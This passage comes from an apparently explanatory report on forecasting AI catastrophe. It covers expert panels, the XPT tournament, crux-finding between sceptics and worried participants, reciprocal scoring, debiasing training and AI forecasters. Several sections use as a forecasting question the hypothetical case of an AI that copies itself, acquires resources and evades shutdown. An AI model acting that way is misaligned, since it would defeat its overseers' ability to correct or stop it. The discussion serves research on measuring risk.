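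**6. Estimate again in private (tested as part of Delphi and IDEA).** The experts give final answers that their colleagues can't see. Those who change their answers say which argument changed their minds, so that the organisers can tell whether they learned something or just drifted towards the group's view.

| | First answer | After coherence check | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researcher | 40% | 25% | 20% |
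| Investigator of cyberattacks | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Security researcher | 8% | 8% | 10% |
| Superforecaster | 5% | 6% | 8% |
| Insurance analyst | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| **Median** | **8%** | **8%** | **10%** |
| **Mean log-odds** | **6.0%** | **5.5%** | **6.8%** |

**7. Combine the answers (averaging is tested, but the best rule for rare events is not).** The median is the middle answer, 10%. To get the other figure, the organisers convert each probability *p* to log-odds,

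ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

then average the five results and convert the average back into a probability. This is another way of calculating the geometric mean of odds. The final answers have average log-odds of −2.61, and

1 / (1 + *e*^2.61) ≈ 6.8%

The two results differ mainly because of the insurance analyst. Without her, the median would be 12.5% and the log-odds figure 12.6%. Including her lowers the median by 2.5 percentage points and the log-odds figure by almost 6 points. Unless she can really tell a 1 in 200 chance from a 1 in 20 chance, the median is safer. The organisers should choose the main figure before they see any answers, so that they can't pick the one they like. They should publish the other beside it.

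They could also "extremize" the result, or push it further from 50%, because each forecaster has only part of the evidence and would be more confident with all of it. Atanasov and colleagues list extremizing among the techniques known to improve forecasts in geopolitical tournaments. Multiplying the average log-odds by 1.5, for example, would turn 6.8% into about 2%. Those tournaments have hundreds of resolved questions to check the multiplier against. Nobody has such outcomes for AI disasters, so the organisers leave the 6.8% unchanged.

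**8. Report the spread (reasonable).** The organisers publish all five final answers, from 0.5% to 20%, along with the first answers and the reasons. The first answers matter because discussion can narrow the range without making anyone better informed. In Lorenz and Fritz's simulations, the spread of the experts' first answers was a better guide to uncertainty than the spread of their final ones. The organisers also report the panel's remaining disagreements. The AI researcher and the insurance analyst agree that AI agents will probably be able to break into a major supplier by 2030, but they disagree about how quickly its customers would recover. The first step towards a better estimate is therefore to study how long firms took to recover from past attacks on their suppliers.

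## Replacing a hard question with an easier one openly

One remedy for question substitution is to substitute deliberately. The forecaster chooses an easier question, says that she is using it, and argues that its answer bears on the hard one.

Suppose a pension fund asks an adviser whether AI will do most office work by 2050. She gives it a 50% chance but doesn't trust that number much, so she also forecasts a 40% chance that, by 2030, insurers will settle most car claims without a person reading them. If that happens, she will raise her figure for 2050 to 65%, and if not, she will lower it to 40%. The fund can check her insurance forecast in 2030 and can argue with her today about whether car claims are a good guide to office work.

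Researchers studying AI catastrophe have tried asking which arguments persuade informed opponents, which near-term events would change people's forecasts, and what other skilled forecasters will predict.

### Paying people to persuade each other

The XPT's organisers could not pay people in 2022 for being right about 2100, so they instead offered bonuses for writing persuasive reasons and accurately predicting other participants' forecasts. If one side had much better arguments, we might expect months of paid debate to move the other side.

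The tournament ran from June to October 2022 in four stages:

1. Participants forecast alone.
2. Experts and superforecasters discussed the questions in separate teams and could revise their forecasts.
3. The organisers formed mixed teams of experts and superforecasters, who argued and revised again.
4. Each team read another team's forecasts and reasons, and its members could revise a last time.

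These were the median estimates for 2100, where a catastrophe means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years:

| | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. It also found that people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Participants' disagreements over AI may therefore have come partly from different views of how dangerous the world is in general, which an argument about AI would not change.

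The format may also have been at fault. One participant, commenting on the institute's announcement, said he had often changed his mind in conversation but perhaps never in a comment thread. Another spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast and often waited more than a week for feedback, and by then he had forgotten his reasoning. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides stubborn. About half of the experts (51%) dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, which left many superforecasters with fewer experts to argue with than the organisers had planned.

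### How much a crux is worth

After the tournament, the institute ran a smaller project in which people who disagreed looked together for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their view of the larger question. A good crux has a reasonably likely answer that would change a person's forecast substantially.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the example of Alice, who thinks an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 is 20% likely. She gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. These numbers fit together, because

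0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% ≈ 20%

If the average of her two future estimates were higher than 20%, she should already be more worried than she is. But she does expect to move in one direction or the other, by an average of

0.35 × 8 + 0.65 × 4.3 ≈ 5.6 percentage points

Rosenberg and colleagues prefer a logarithmic measure, because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. If a person's estimate is now *p* and an answer would change it to *q*, that answer is worth

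*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

The value of the crux is the average over its possible answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is. For Alice it is 0.0104. The researchers compare this with the value of an oracle that could tell her for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The same formula, with *q* at 100% or 0%, gives 0.50 for the oracle. So a question that would move Alice's estimate by several points is worth only about 2% as much to her as certainty.

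Forecasters can also join several cruxes into a conditional tree, in which the answer to one question determines what to ask next. With invented numbers, suppose an expert gives a 30% chance that evaluators will find by 2030 that an AI system can evade shutdown. If they do, she thinks it equally likely that the major powers will or won't agree on strict limits by 2035. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 8% with the limits, 24% without them, and 4% if the evaluators find nothing. Her overall estimate is

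0.3 × (0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 24%) + 0.7 × 4% = 7.6%

By 2030 she will know which branch she is on, and her estimate will be either 16% or 4%. A chain of steps like Carlsmith's follows only the path on which everything goes wrong, whereas a tree also covers the other paths. In a separate project, the Forecasting Research Institute uses AI experts' forecasts to look for the tree most informative about AI risk.

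Conditional forecasts are easy to misread as causal claims. A forecaster might say she would be more worried if governments passed strict AI laws by 2030, even if she thinks the laws would help, because she expects governments to pass them only after something frightening has happened. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most of their participants answered this way, treating the event as evidence about the world, so the answers don't show which policies would reduce the risk.

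### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

The project, which ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree to describe each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. The organisers chose 11 sceptics from the XPT who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1%, nine of whom were superforecasters. They also recruited 11 worried participants, AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, starting with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The two groups' estimates therefore measure the disagreement between these participants, not what experts in general believe.

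An "existential catastrophe" meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the worried group spent a median of 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two tried to summarise each other's views before proposing cruxes.

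Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions on which everyone spent about ten minutes, and asked for about an hour's work on each of four. For each question, participants gave the chance of a "yes" and their estimate of the risk if that happened, and the researchers worked out what the estimate would be after a "no". The table gives some of the medians:

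| Event by 2030 | Worried group: chance | Worried group: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
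| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row don't have to fit together as one person's would.

The median participant in each group would learn nothing from the question about economic growth, although people often discuss growth as a sign of dangerous AI. Many participants thought 4% growth was neither surprising nor clearly related to the risk. Among the questions due by 2030, the most informative one for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants trusted these people to notice important evidence, though participants may also have wanted to agree with their peers.

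### Why the gap barely closed

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% during the project, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate didn't cause all of this small movement. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

The best shared crux was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with two participants, whom they call Blake and Yael:

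| | Current estimate | Chance of "yes" | Estimate if yes | Estimate if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 0.2% | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (worried) | 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

They start 22.7 percentage points apart. A "yes" would widen the gap to about 30 points and a "no" would narrow it to about 19. The researchers combine the two people's chances of a "yes" into a compromise of 22%, using the geometric mean of odds. The expected gap is then

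0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

so the answer should bring Blake and Yael about one point closer. On the researchers' logarithmic measure, it removes about 5% of their disagreement.

Even this modest figure depends on using the compromise probability. If we use Yael's own 31.5% chance of a "yes", the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because she has no reason to expect her estimate to fall on average. If we use Blake's 15%, the gap shrinks to about 21 points, because he thinks "no" is likelier than she does and so expects her to become less worried. Resolving the crux should narrow the gap on average only to the extent that Yael is overestimating the chance of a "yes".

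The answers to some questions would push people further apart. Riley, a worried participant, put the risk at 30% and would raise it to 33.8% if the named safety researchers did not halve their estimates. Claire, a sceptic who put it at one in a billion, would ignore those researchers whatever they said. Both thought the researchers were unlikely to halve their estimates, so the most probable answer would increase the disagreement.

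One of the project's four possible explanations for the gap was that people had not engaged with each other's arguments. There was moderate evidence against this. When the organisers asked for the best arguments on each side, the two groups gave largely similar lists. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed an exception. The worried group's list included the argument that survival requires many things to go right, and the sceptics' version of that list left it out. The sceptics had a matching argument, that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Each side may have treated the outcome it expected as the default and the other outcome as needing a long chain of events, which is the same layout problem that affects forecasts made in steps.

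Different expectations about the next few years also explained little. For the median person in each group, their own best question was worth only about 5% (worried) or 10% (sceptics) as much as the oracle. This may partly reflect how the researchers asked, since they took the questions one at a time and don't know how far several surprises together would move people. People may also picture different events from the same words. If asked to suppose that an AI resists being shut down, a worried person may imagine it defying a government, while a sceptic may imagine a program that meets the definition on a technicality.

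Small probabilities also limit how much a crux can be expected to move a forecast. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't coherently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

Longer-range expectations explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. When the organisers asked about a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and widespread misery, the worried group put the total probability at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%. The worried group placed most of that probability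 before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs over the whole period. Much of the disagreement was therefore about timing and how hard it would be to kill everyone.

The last explanation was a difference in worldview. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many species that died out after humans arrived. These are different reference classes, and no event due by 2030 would show which one fits advanced AI. The sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated.

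The lack of agreement isn't unusual for this kind of project. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such collaborations said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) have since published a peer-reviewed account of the AI project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, but most of the project's cruxes won't have answers until 2030. The project had only 22 participants, so the ranking of many of the questions could easily have come out differently. So far, the method has mainly helped by identifying which parts of the disagreement could soon be settled by evidence and which probably can't be.

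### Predicting what another panel will say

If people treat the opinions of forecasters they trust as evidence, organisers can ask them to predict those opinions directly. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing skilled forecasters into two panels that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other panel's median answer, and the people who come closest win money. Organisers can therefore identify the winners without waiting until 2100. If the other panel is working carefully, the best way to predict its answer should be to work out the true answer carefully too.

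Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with each other doesn't guarantee that they will work hard on the question. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Whichever number they settle on, anyone who alone gives a different one loses the prize. But if they know that one of them always does the serious modelling, the other two must do it too in order to win, provided that it leads everyone to the same number.

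The researchers tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021 they asked people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. After exclusions, 1,284 people remained, randomly assigned to three groups. In one group, the five most accurate people would each win $100. In another, the same prizes would go to the five whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, the prizes would go to people drawn at random. Seventeen superforecasters also answered the questions.

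The table gives each group's median error on a standardised scale, where a lower number is better and zero is the control group's mean:

| What the prize depended on | Error in best estimates | Error across the full range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance (control group) | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Matching the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Accuracy (superforecasters) | −0.87 | −0.82 |

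For best estimates, predicting the superforecasters' forecasts worked as well as predicting the outcome, and both beat the control group. People also gave a range of values for each quantity, and the group paid for accuracy did significantly better on these ranges (*p* = 0.03). The researchers registered their design and analysis in advance, but the paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

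The obvious objection is that the method may reward a shared error. A forecaster who thinks extinction from AI is 5% likely, but expects the other panel to say 0.4%, will earn more by writing 0.4%. Karger and colleagues reply that organisers should choose forecasters with strong records, whom nobody would expect to be biased. They have a similar answer for someone who knows a fact that others may have missed. If each of 50 people on the other panel has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is

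0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%

so she should usually let the fact affect her prediction.

These replies work well for oil prices, but nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction. Forecasters' chances of finding a fact also aren't independent if they all read the same sources. The researchers' mathematical model doesn't resolve these problems, because it assumes that each forecaster's information is centred on the truth and that their errors are independent. In the experiment, the superforecasters were more accurate than everyone else, so predicting their forecasts was a good substitute for predicting the outcome. If a panel is wrong about AI, the incentive to predict its answers will make other people's forecasts wrong too.

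Such results are hard to interpret. In the XPT, for example, the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every extinction risk. They may have been better judges in general, but someone whose own view is close to the typical one can also predict other people well by assuming that they agree with her.

Reciprocal scoring is more useful for questions that will never have an observable answer, such as how many lives a policy would save. Comparing deaths with and without a mask mandate can mislead, because governments may impose mandates when deaths are already rising. Karger and colleagues instead asked superforecasters to predict each other's estimates of what would happen if the US government immediately introduced each of 13 pandemic policies. Organisers who use the method for AI should also ask forecasters privately for their own beliefs, and compare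 these with the predictions they submit for the prize, to check whether the prize is changing what they report.

### When the exchange got lost in the reporting

LEAP's organisers used a related method when they asked what percentage of panelists would choose the slow, moderate or rapid scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. The panel will choose after seeing what happened, so its verdict should be better informed than a prediction made today.

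The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but a share of panelists is not a probability. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a probability *p*. She expects a share *a* of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a share *b* to choose it if progress is not. The average share she should expect is

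*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

Three panelists with very different beliefs can get the same result:

| Chance of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it is | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 20% | **23%** |
| 20% | 75% | 10% | **23%** |
| 40% | 50% | 5% | **23%** |

The answer equals the probability in general only if everyone on the panel would recognise rapid progress and nobody would see it where there was none. Even then, the panelist has to report the average share. The institute's squared-error scoring rewards this, but a panelist might instead report the single most likely share, which would be 10% in the second row.

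Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum also doubted that respondents had understood the question, which was more than three pages long and mostly described the scenarios. One superforecaster on the panel said he had answered as if it asked for the chance of each scenario. The report contained three versions: the question asked about shares of panelists, a footnote described the probability that panelists would choose a scenario, and the main text gave the probability of the scenario. Respondents could have mixed these up just as the survey's writers did, and correcting the report can't show which question each respondent had in mind.

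The institute's researchers defended the design by arguing that reasonable people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, so a direct probability could never be scored, but a prediction about the panel can be. They said the design also limits the influence of stubborn people, because someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still give a useful forecast of what her colleagues will say. One of the researchers added that each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence.

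These reasons justify asking about the panel, but not reporting the answer as something else. The corrected report and forum post say the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

The critics suggested also asking panelists for their own probability of each scenario and for the share of the panel that would recognise it if it happened. The organisers could score the answers about the panel and report the probabilities separately. Readers could then see whether a low answer for "rapid" came from doubts about AI or about the panel.

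A separate complaint was that even the slow scenario described a lot of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and can plan and book a family holiday as well as a good travel agent. Household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help. The survey had no option for less progress. One critic thought the whole scenario had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening by the end of 2030, and worried that calling it "slow" would make respondents treat it as the least that could happen.

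One of the report's authors replied that the question asked for the *best match*, so the "slow" scenario also covers anything slower. The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it, and some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. The author agreed that the report should have made the "best match" wording clear, but said that adding scenarios would lengthen an already long survey.

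The reply explains how to interpret the answers, but it doesn't rule out anchoring. A person who expects AI to stall and a person who expects everything in the slow scenario would both predict many votes for "slow", so the results don't distinguish between them. The complaint now looks weaker for programming, where AI has improved quickly since the survey, than for household robots. The organisers could test whether the scenarios affected forecasts by adding a "little or no progress" option for a randomly chosen half of the panel. If the forecasts for "rapid" fell in that half, the choice of scenarios would have affected more than the slow end of the scale.

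## Whether training, warnings or AI forecasters reduce bias

Debiasing means reducing errors that consistently go in one direction. Suppose a forecaster neglects deadlines, giving an AI milestone the same probability by 2030 as by 2040. A survey organiser could warn her that people often do this, train her with examples and exercises, or give her feedback by scoring her past forecasts. He could also change the procedure, as structured protocols do, for example by asking her about both dates side by side. Or he could replace her with another judge, such as an AI system.

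### Warnings and considering the opposite

Warnings are easy to give but usually have little effect. Most people still got the bat-and-ball puzzle wrong after being warned to be careful. People can know that a bias exists without noticing when it affects them, and they can't learn from a general warning how far to adjust their answers.

In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston compared a warning with a more specific instruction. Students who supported or opposed the death penalty read two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Students tend to find fault with the study they disagree with and come away more convinced of their own view. Asking one group to be as objective and unbiased as possible made little difference. The researchers told another group to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study the same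 way if it had reached the opposite result. This instruction, known as "consider the opposite", largely removed the effect.

Asking people why a suggested number might be wrong weakens anchoring. In 2000 Thomas Mussweiler and two colleagues asked German car experts to value a used car after mentioning a high or a low price. When they also asked why that price might be wrong, its influence on the valuations fell by about two-thirds.

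An expert who gives high-level machine intelligence an 80% chance of arriving by 2040 could imagine that it is 2040 and it hasn't arrived, then explain why. But listing only reasons for delay will probably lower her estimate even if 80% was right, so she should also explain how it might arrive early.

### Training games

In a 2015 paper, Carey Morewedge and colleagues tested computer games and videos designed to reduce biases in intelligence analysis. Players made decisions in a story, received feedback on their own biases and practised avoiding them. Their scores on tests of bias fell by at least 32% straight after the game and were still at least 24% lower two months or more later. The videos reduced bias by at least 19% at both times. People also improved on kinds of problem the training had not covered.

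The researchers set these tests of bias themselves, so participants may have guessed what they were for. A 2019 study by Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge avoided this problem by using a business case that 290 graduate students solved as part of their courses. The case was based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Some students happened to receive the training before the case and others after it. Those trained before the case were 29% less likely to choose the inferior option that confirmed their initial view.

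The benefit therefore carried over to a realistic decision that students made without being reminded of the training. But neither study measured whether people became better at forecasting events.

### An hour of forecasting training

The Good Judgment Project tested training in four forecasting seasons from 2011 to 2015, randomly assigning volunteers in each season to receive it or not. The training took less than an hour and taught people to start from a reference class and its base rate, average independent estimates, use statistical models where they existed, and watch for common biases such as overconfidence. Participants then chose which of 100 to 150 questions on politics and economics to forecast.

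| Season | Trained forecasters | Untrained forecasters | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 119 | 152 | 10% |
| 2012–13 | 205 | 194 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 97 | 116 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 131 | 102 | 7% |

The improvement was statistically significant every year. The trained group was still ahead at the end of each season, which lasted up to ten months. It's unclear whether the benefit would last for years, because the organisers offered new versions of the training each season. They also left out anyone who had attempted 30 questions or fewer, so the results come only from people who kept going.

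In the final season, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used. Forecasts that drew on a reference class were more accurate, while political principles, such as considering the most powerful players, showed no clear benefit. But forecasters chose when to use each principle, so they may have used reference classes mainly on questions where a good one was available, which is seldom true of questions about advanced AI.

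People who returned for another season were not significantly more accurate than newcomers, though those who updated their forecasts on each question more often did better.

### Less bias or less noise?

The training was meant to reduce biases, but a better score doesn't show that it did. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, divided the improvement into three parts. They illustrate these with a forecaster who must estimate the probability that two fair coins will both land heads. If she knows nothing else, she should say 25%.

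- **Information.** She sees the first coin land, and says 50% after heads and 0% after tails. Her answers vary, but they vary with the truth.
- **Bias.** She wrongly thinks that the coins land heads 60% of the time, and says 36%.
- **Noise.** She sees an unrelated coin and mistakes it for one of the two. Her answers jump between 0% and 50% for no good reason.

In their model, all the evidence that bears on an event adds up to a number, *Z**, and the event happens if *Z** is above zero. A forecaster's reading of the evidence is another number, *Z*. The three parts are then

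bias = mean of *Z* − mean of *Z**

information = covariance of *Z* and *Z**

noise = variance of *Z* − covariance of *Z* and *Z**

Satopää and colleagues fitted this model to forecasts made 30 days before each question was settled. Training lowered the average Brier score of people working alone from 0.21 to 0.19. The table shows how much of the comparison group's score each part removed:

| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
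|---|---|---|---|
| Training people who work alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training people who work in teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Putting trained people into teams | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecasters instead of untrained individuals | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

Training helped almost entirely by reducing noise. The researchers suspect that training gave people a finer sense of what probabilities mean, for example that 95% implies odds of 19 to 1 and 90% only 9 to 1. Only teamwork clearly reduced bias, perhaps because the organisers had warned teams about groupthink and told members to question one another. The superforecasters also showed little bias, but the organisers had selected them for accuracy, so their results don't show what training can do.

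The difference between bias and noise matters most to someone who consults a panel. Suppose each expert's forecast of some percentage is 10 points too low on average, with independent scatter that has a standard deviation of 20 points. These are the average squared errors with and without two imaginary kinds of training:

| | One expert | Average of 100 experts |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 500 | 104 |
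| Training that halves the scatter | 200 | 101 |
| Training that halves the bias | 425 | 29 |

Halving the scatter makes each expert much more accurate but barely helps the panel, because averaging had already removed nearly all of the noise. Most of the panel's error disappears if the bias is halved instead, even though that does little for a single expert. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, found a similar pattern in real geopolitical forecasts. Simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise, while more complex methods such as prediction markets also reduced bias and made better use of information.

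However, bias in the 2021 model means only a tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low across all the questions. Overconfidence counts as noise, though most psychologists would call it a bias and the training was partly meant to reduce it. Errors that push forecasts up on some questions and down on others also count as noise. For example, forecasters who let worry guide their answers might overestimate frightening events and underestimate dull ones. If they all do this on the same questions, averaging their forecasts won't remove the error. So some of the "noise" that training removed may have been error that averaging would have left in place.

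Most groups in the tournament overestimated the chance that the status quo would change, but forecasters have more often expected too little change in AI test scores. Training that teaches people to expect continuity could therefore improve geopolitical forecasts and make AI forecasts worse.

### AI systems as forecasters

An AI forecaster is usually a large language model that searches for news and data, reasons about a question and gives a probability. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a public test that uses only questions about the future, so that models cannot have already seen the answers. Half of the basic questions come from data series, such as share prices or counts of protests, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In the first round, the median forecast of 39 superforecasters was more accurate than the best language model's forecasts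 (*p* = 0.01).

By July 2026 the gap had nearly closed, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Its *p*-value was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had *p*-values of about 0.15. These results are compatible with equal accuracy but don't prove it. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions.

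The superforecasters had last answered in 2024, on different questions, so the institute had to estimate statistically how they would compare now. It acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable over time and plans a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters had mostly worked alone and seldom updated their answers, though teamwork and updating are central to their usual method. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison, but its point about teamwork fits the evidence that teams do better.

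AI systems may be copying the market. GPT-4.5, an earlier model, gave forecasts that correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum analysis, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had reliably beaten the price they were given, after allowing for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Using the market price is sensible if the aim is a good forecast, but a system that depends on it can't help much where no market exists.

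AI systems have also done well in open competition. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The forecaster behind the newsletter Telling the Future, who works with an AI forecasting company, compares recent tournament results to exhibition matches because they aren't strict head-to-head tests.

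Metaculus, the forecasting platform that runs the cup, also holds a stricter comparison between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero means the two sides did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer. The summer difference is too small to distinguish from chance (*p* = 0.935), though the top four individuals were still human.

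A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the best ten. If the bots' errors had been independent and in no particular direction, most of them should have cancelled out in a larger team. The weaker bots may have shared the same errors, or they may have diluted good forecasts with uninformed ones.

### Telling a language model to avoid bias

Warnings don't seem to work well on language models either. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 38 versions of the instructions on four models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Each model answered 100 questions that were due after its training data ended. One version simply asked for a probability, and the researchers compared the others with it. The table shows some of the results, where a negative number is an improvement:

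| Added instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Start from how often similar events have happened | −0.011 |
| Beware of overconfidence | 0.000 |
| Beware of anchoring | +0.001 |
| Avoid a bias towards round numbers | +0.011 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |

The models' average scores were between 0.21 and 0.23, so most of these changes are small, and only the last one in the table is statistically significant. The advice to use Bayesian reasoning moved the models' answers further from 50%, from an average distance of 13 percentage points to 20, but the answers weren't accurate enough to justify the extra confidence. Bayesian reasoning means starting with a probability and revising it by a mathematical rule as evidence comes in, which is sound in principle.

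In a second experiment, which added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, no set of instructions reliably improved forecasts. All the models tested are now old, and newer ones may make better use of such instructions. AI forecasts have since improved because of better models and changes in procedure. Cassi's system, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent evidence on each, collects forecasts from several models and has another model review the reasoning.

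### Do AI systems contradict themselves?

People may overestimate how likely a disaster is because it would be terrible. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar error in six small language models.

They gave each model facts about a case, such as a student who had failed every course, and asked how likely the student was to drop out. In a new session they gave the same facts with the costs of two mistakes: helping a student who would have stayed anyway, and failing to help one who leaves. If the first costs $100 and the second $1,000, helping is worthwhile when the probability of dropping out is above

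100 / (100 + 1,000) ≈ 9%

The costs should affect the decision but not the probability. Yet the models changed their probabilities when the costs appeared, and sometimes chose actions that contradicted the probabilities they had just given. Training on worked examples made them much more coherent, even on unfamiliar subjects and when the same choice was described as a bet or as insurance.

This is better evidence that training transfers than most studies of people provide, but it concerns coherence, not accuracy. The researchers taught each model to stick to its own original probability, whether or not that was right. They also cite evidence that the most advanced models are already fairly but not perfectly coherent. The experiment involved decisions with stated costs, so it doesn't show whether a leading model would give different dates for automating all tasks and for automating all occupations,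 as human experts do.

### From next month to the next century

Even if AI systems now match superforecasters on short-range questions, that is weak evidence that their forecasts for 2060 are accurate. ForecastBench includes data questions with deadlines up to ten years away, but the first ten-year questions won't have answers until 2034. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that most of the questions settled so far had the shortest deadlines. An AI system can find last month's inflation figure faster than any person, but this advantage shrinks when the answer depends on future inventions and political choices.

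Researchers could test long-range forecasting skill by training a model only on text written before, say, 1990 and asking it about the following 25 years. They would have to make sure that no later knowledge had leaked in. Success would still not show that the model could foresee a change with no precedent in its training data.

AI systems also have a known weakness on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. The blog Astral Codex Ten reported in November 2026 that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested this about a year earlier and found them significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. This is a second-hand account of a test on older systems. The experts the blog consulted expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on such questions.

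Questions about the effects of a policy are harder still, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The institute is therefore studying forecasts of the strategy game Freeciv. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay from that point many times to see what difference the decision made. AI systems that forecast well in Freeciv might still fail on real policies, where the rules are unknown.

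### Asking an AI system about AI

Language models are trained on text that includes expert surveys, forecasting sites and decades of argument about when human-level AI will arrive. A model asked for a date may reproduce a typical human answer instead of working one out, so its agreement with experts is only weak evidence that they are right.

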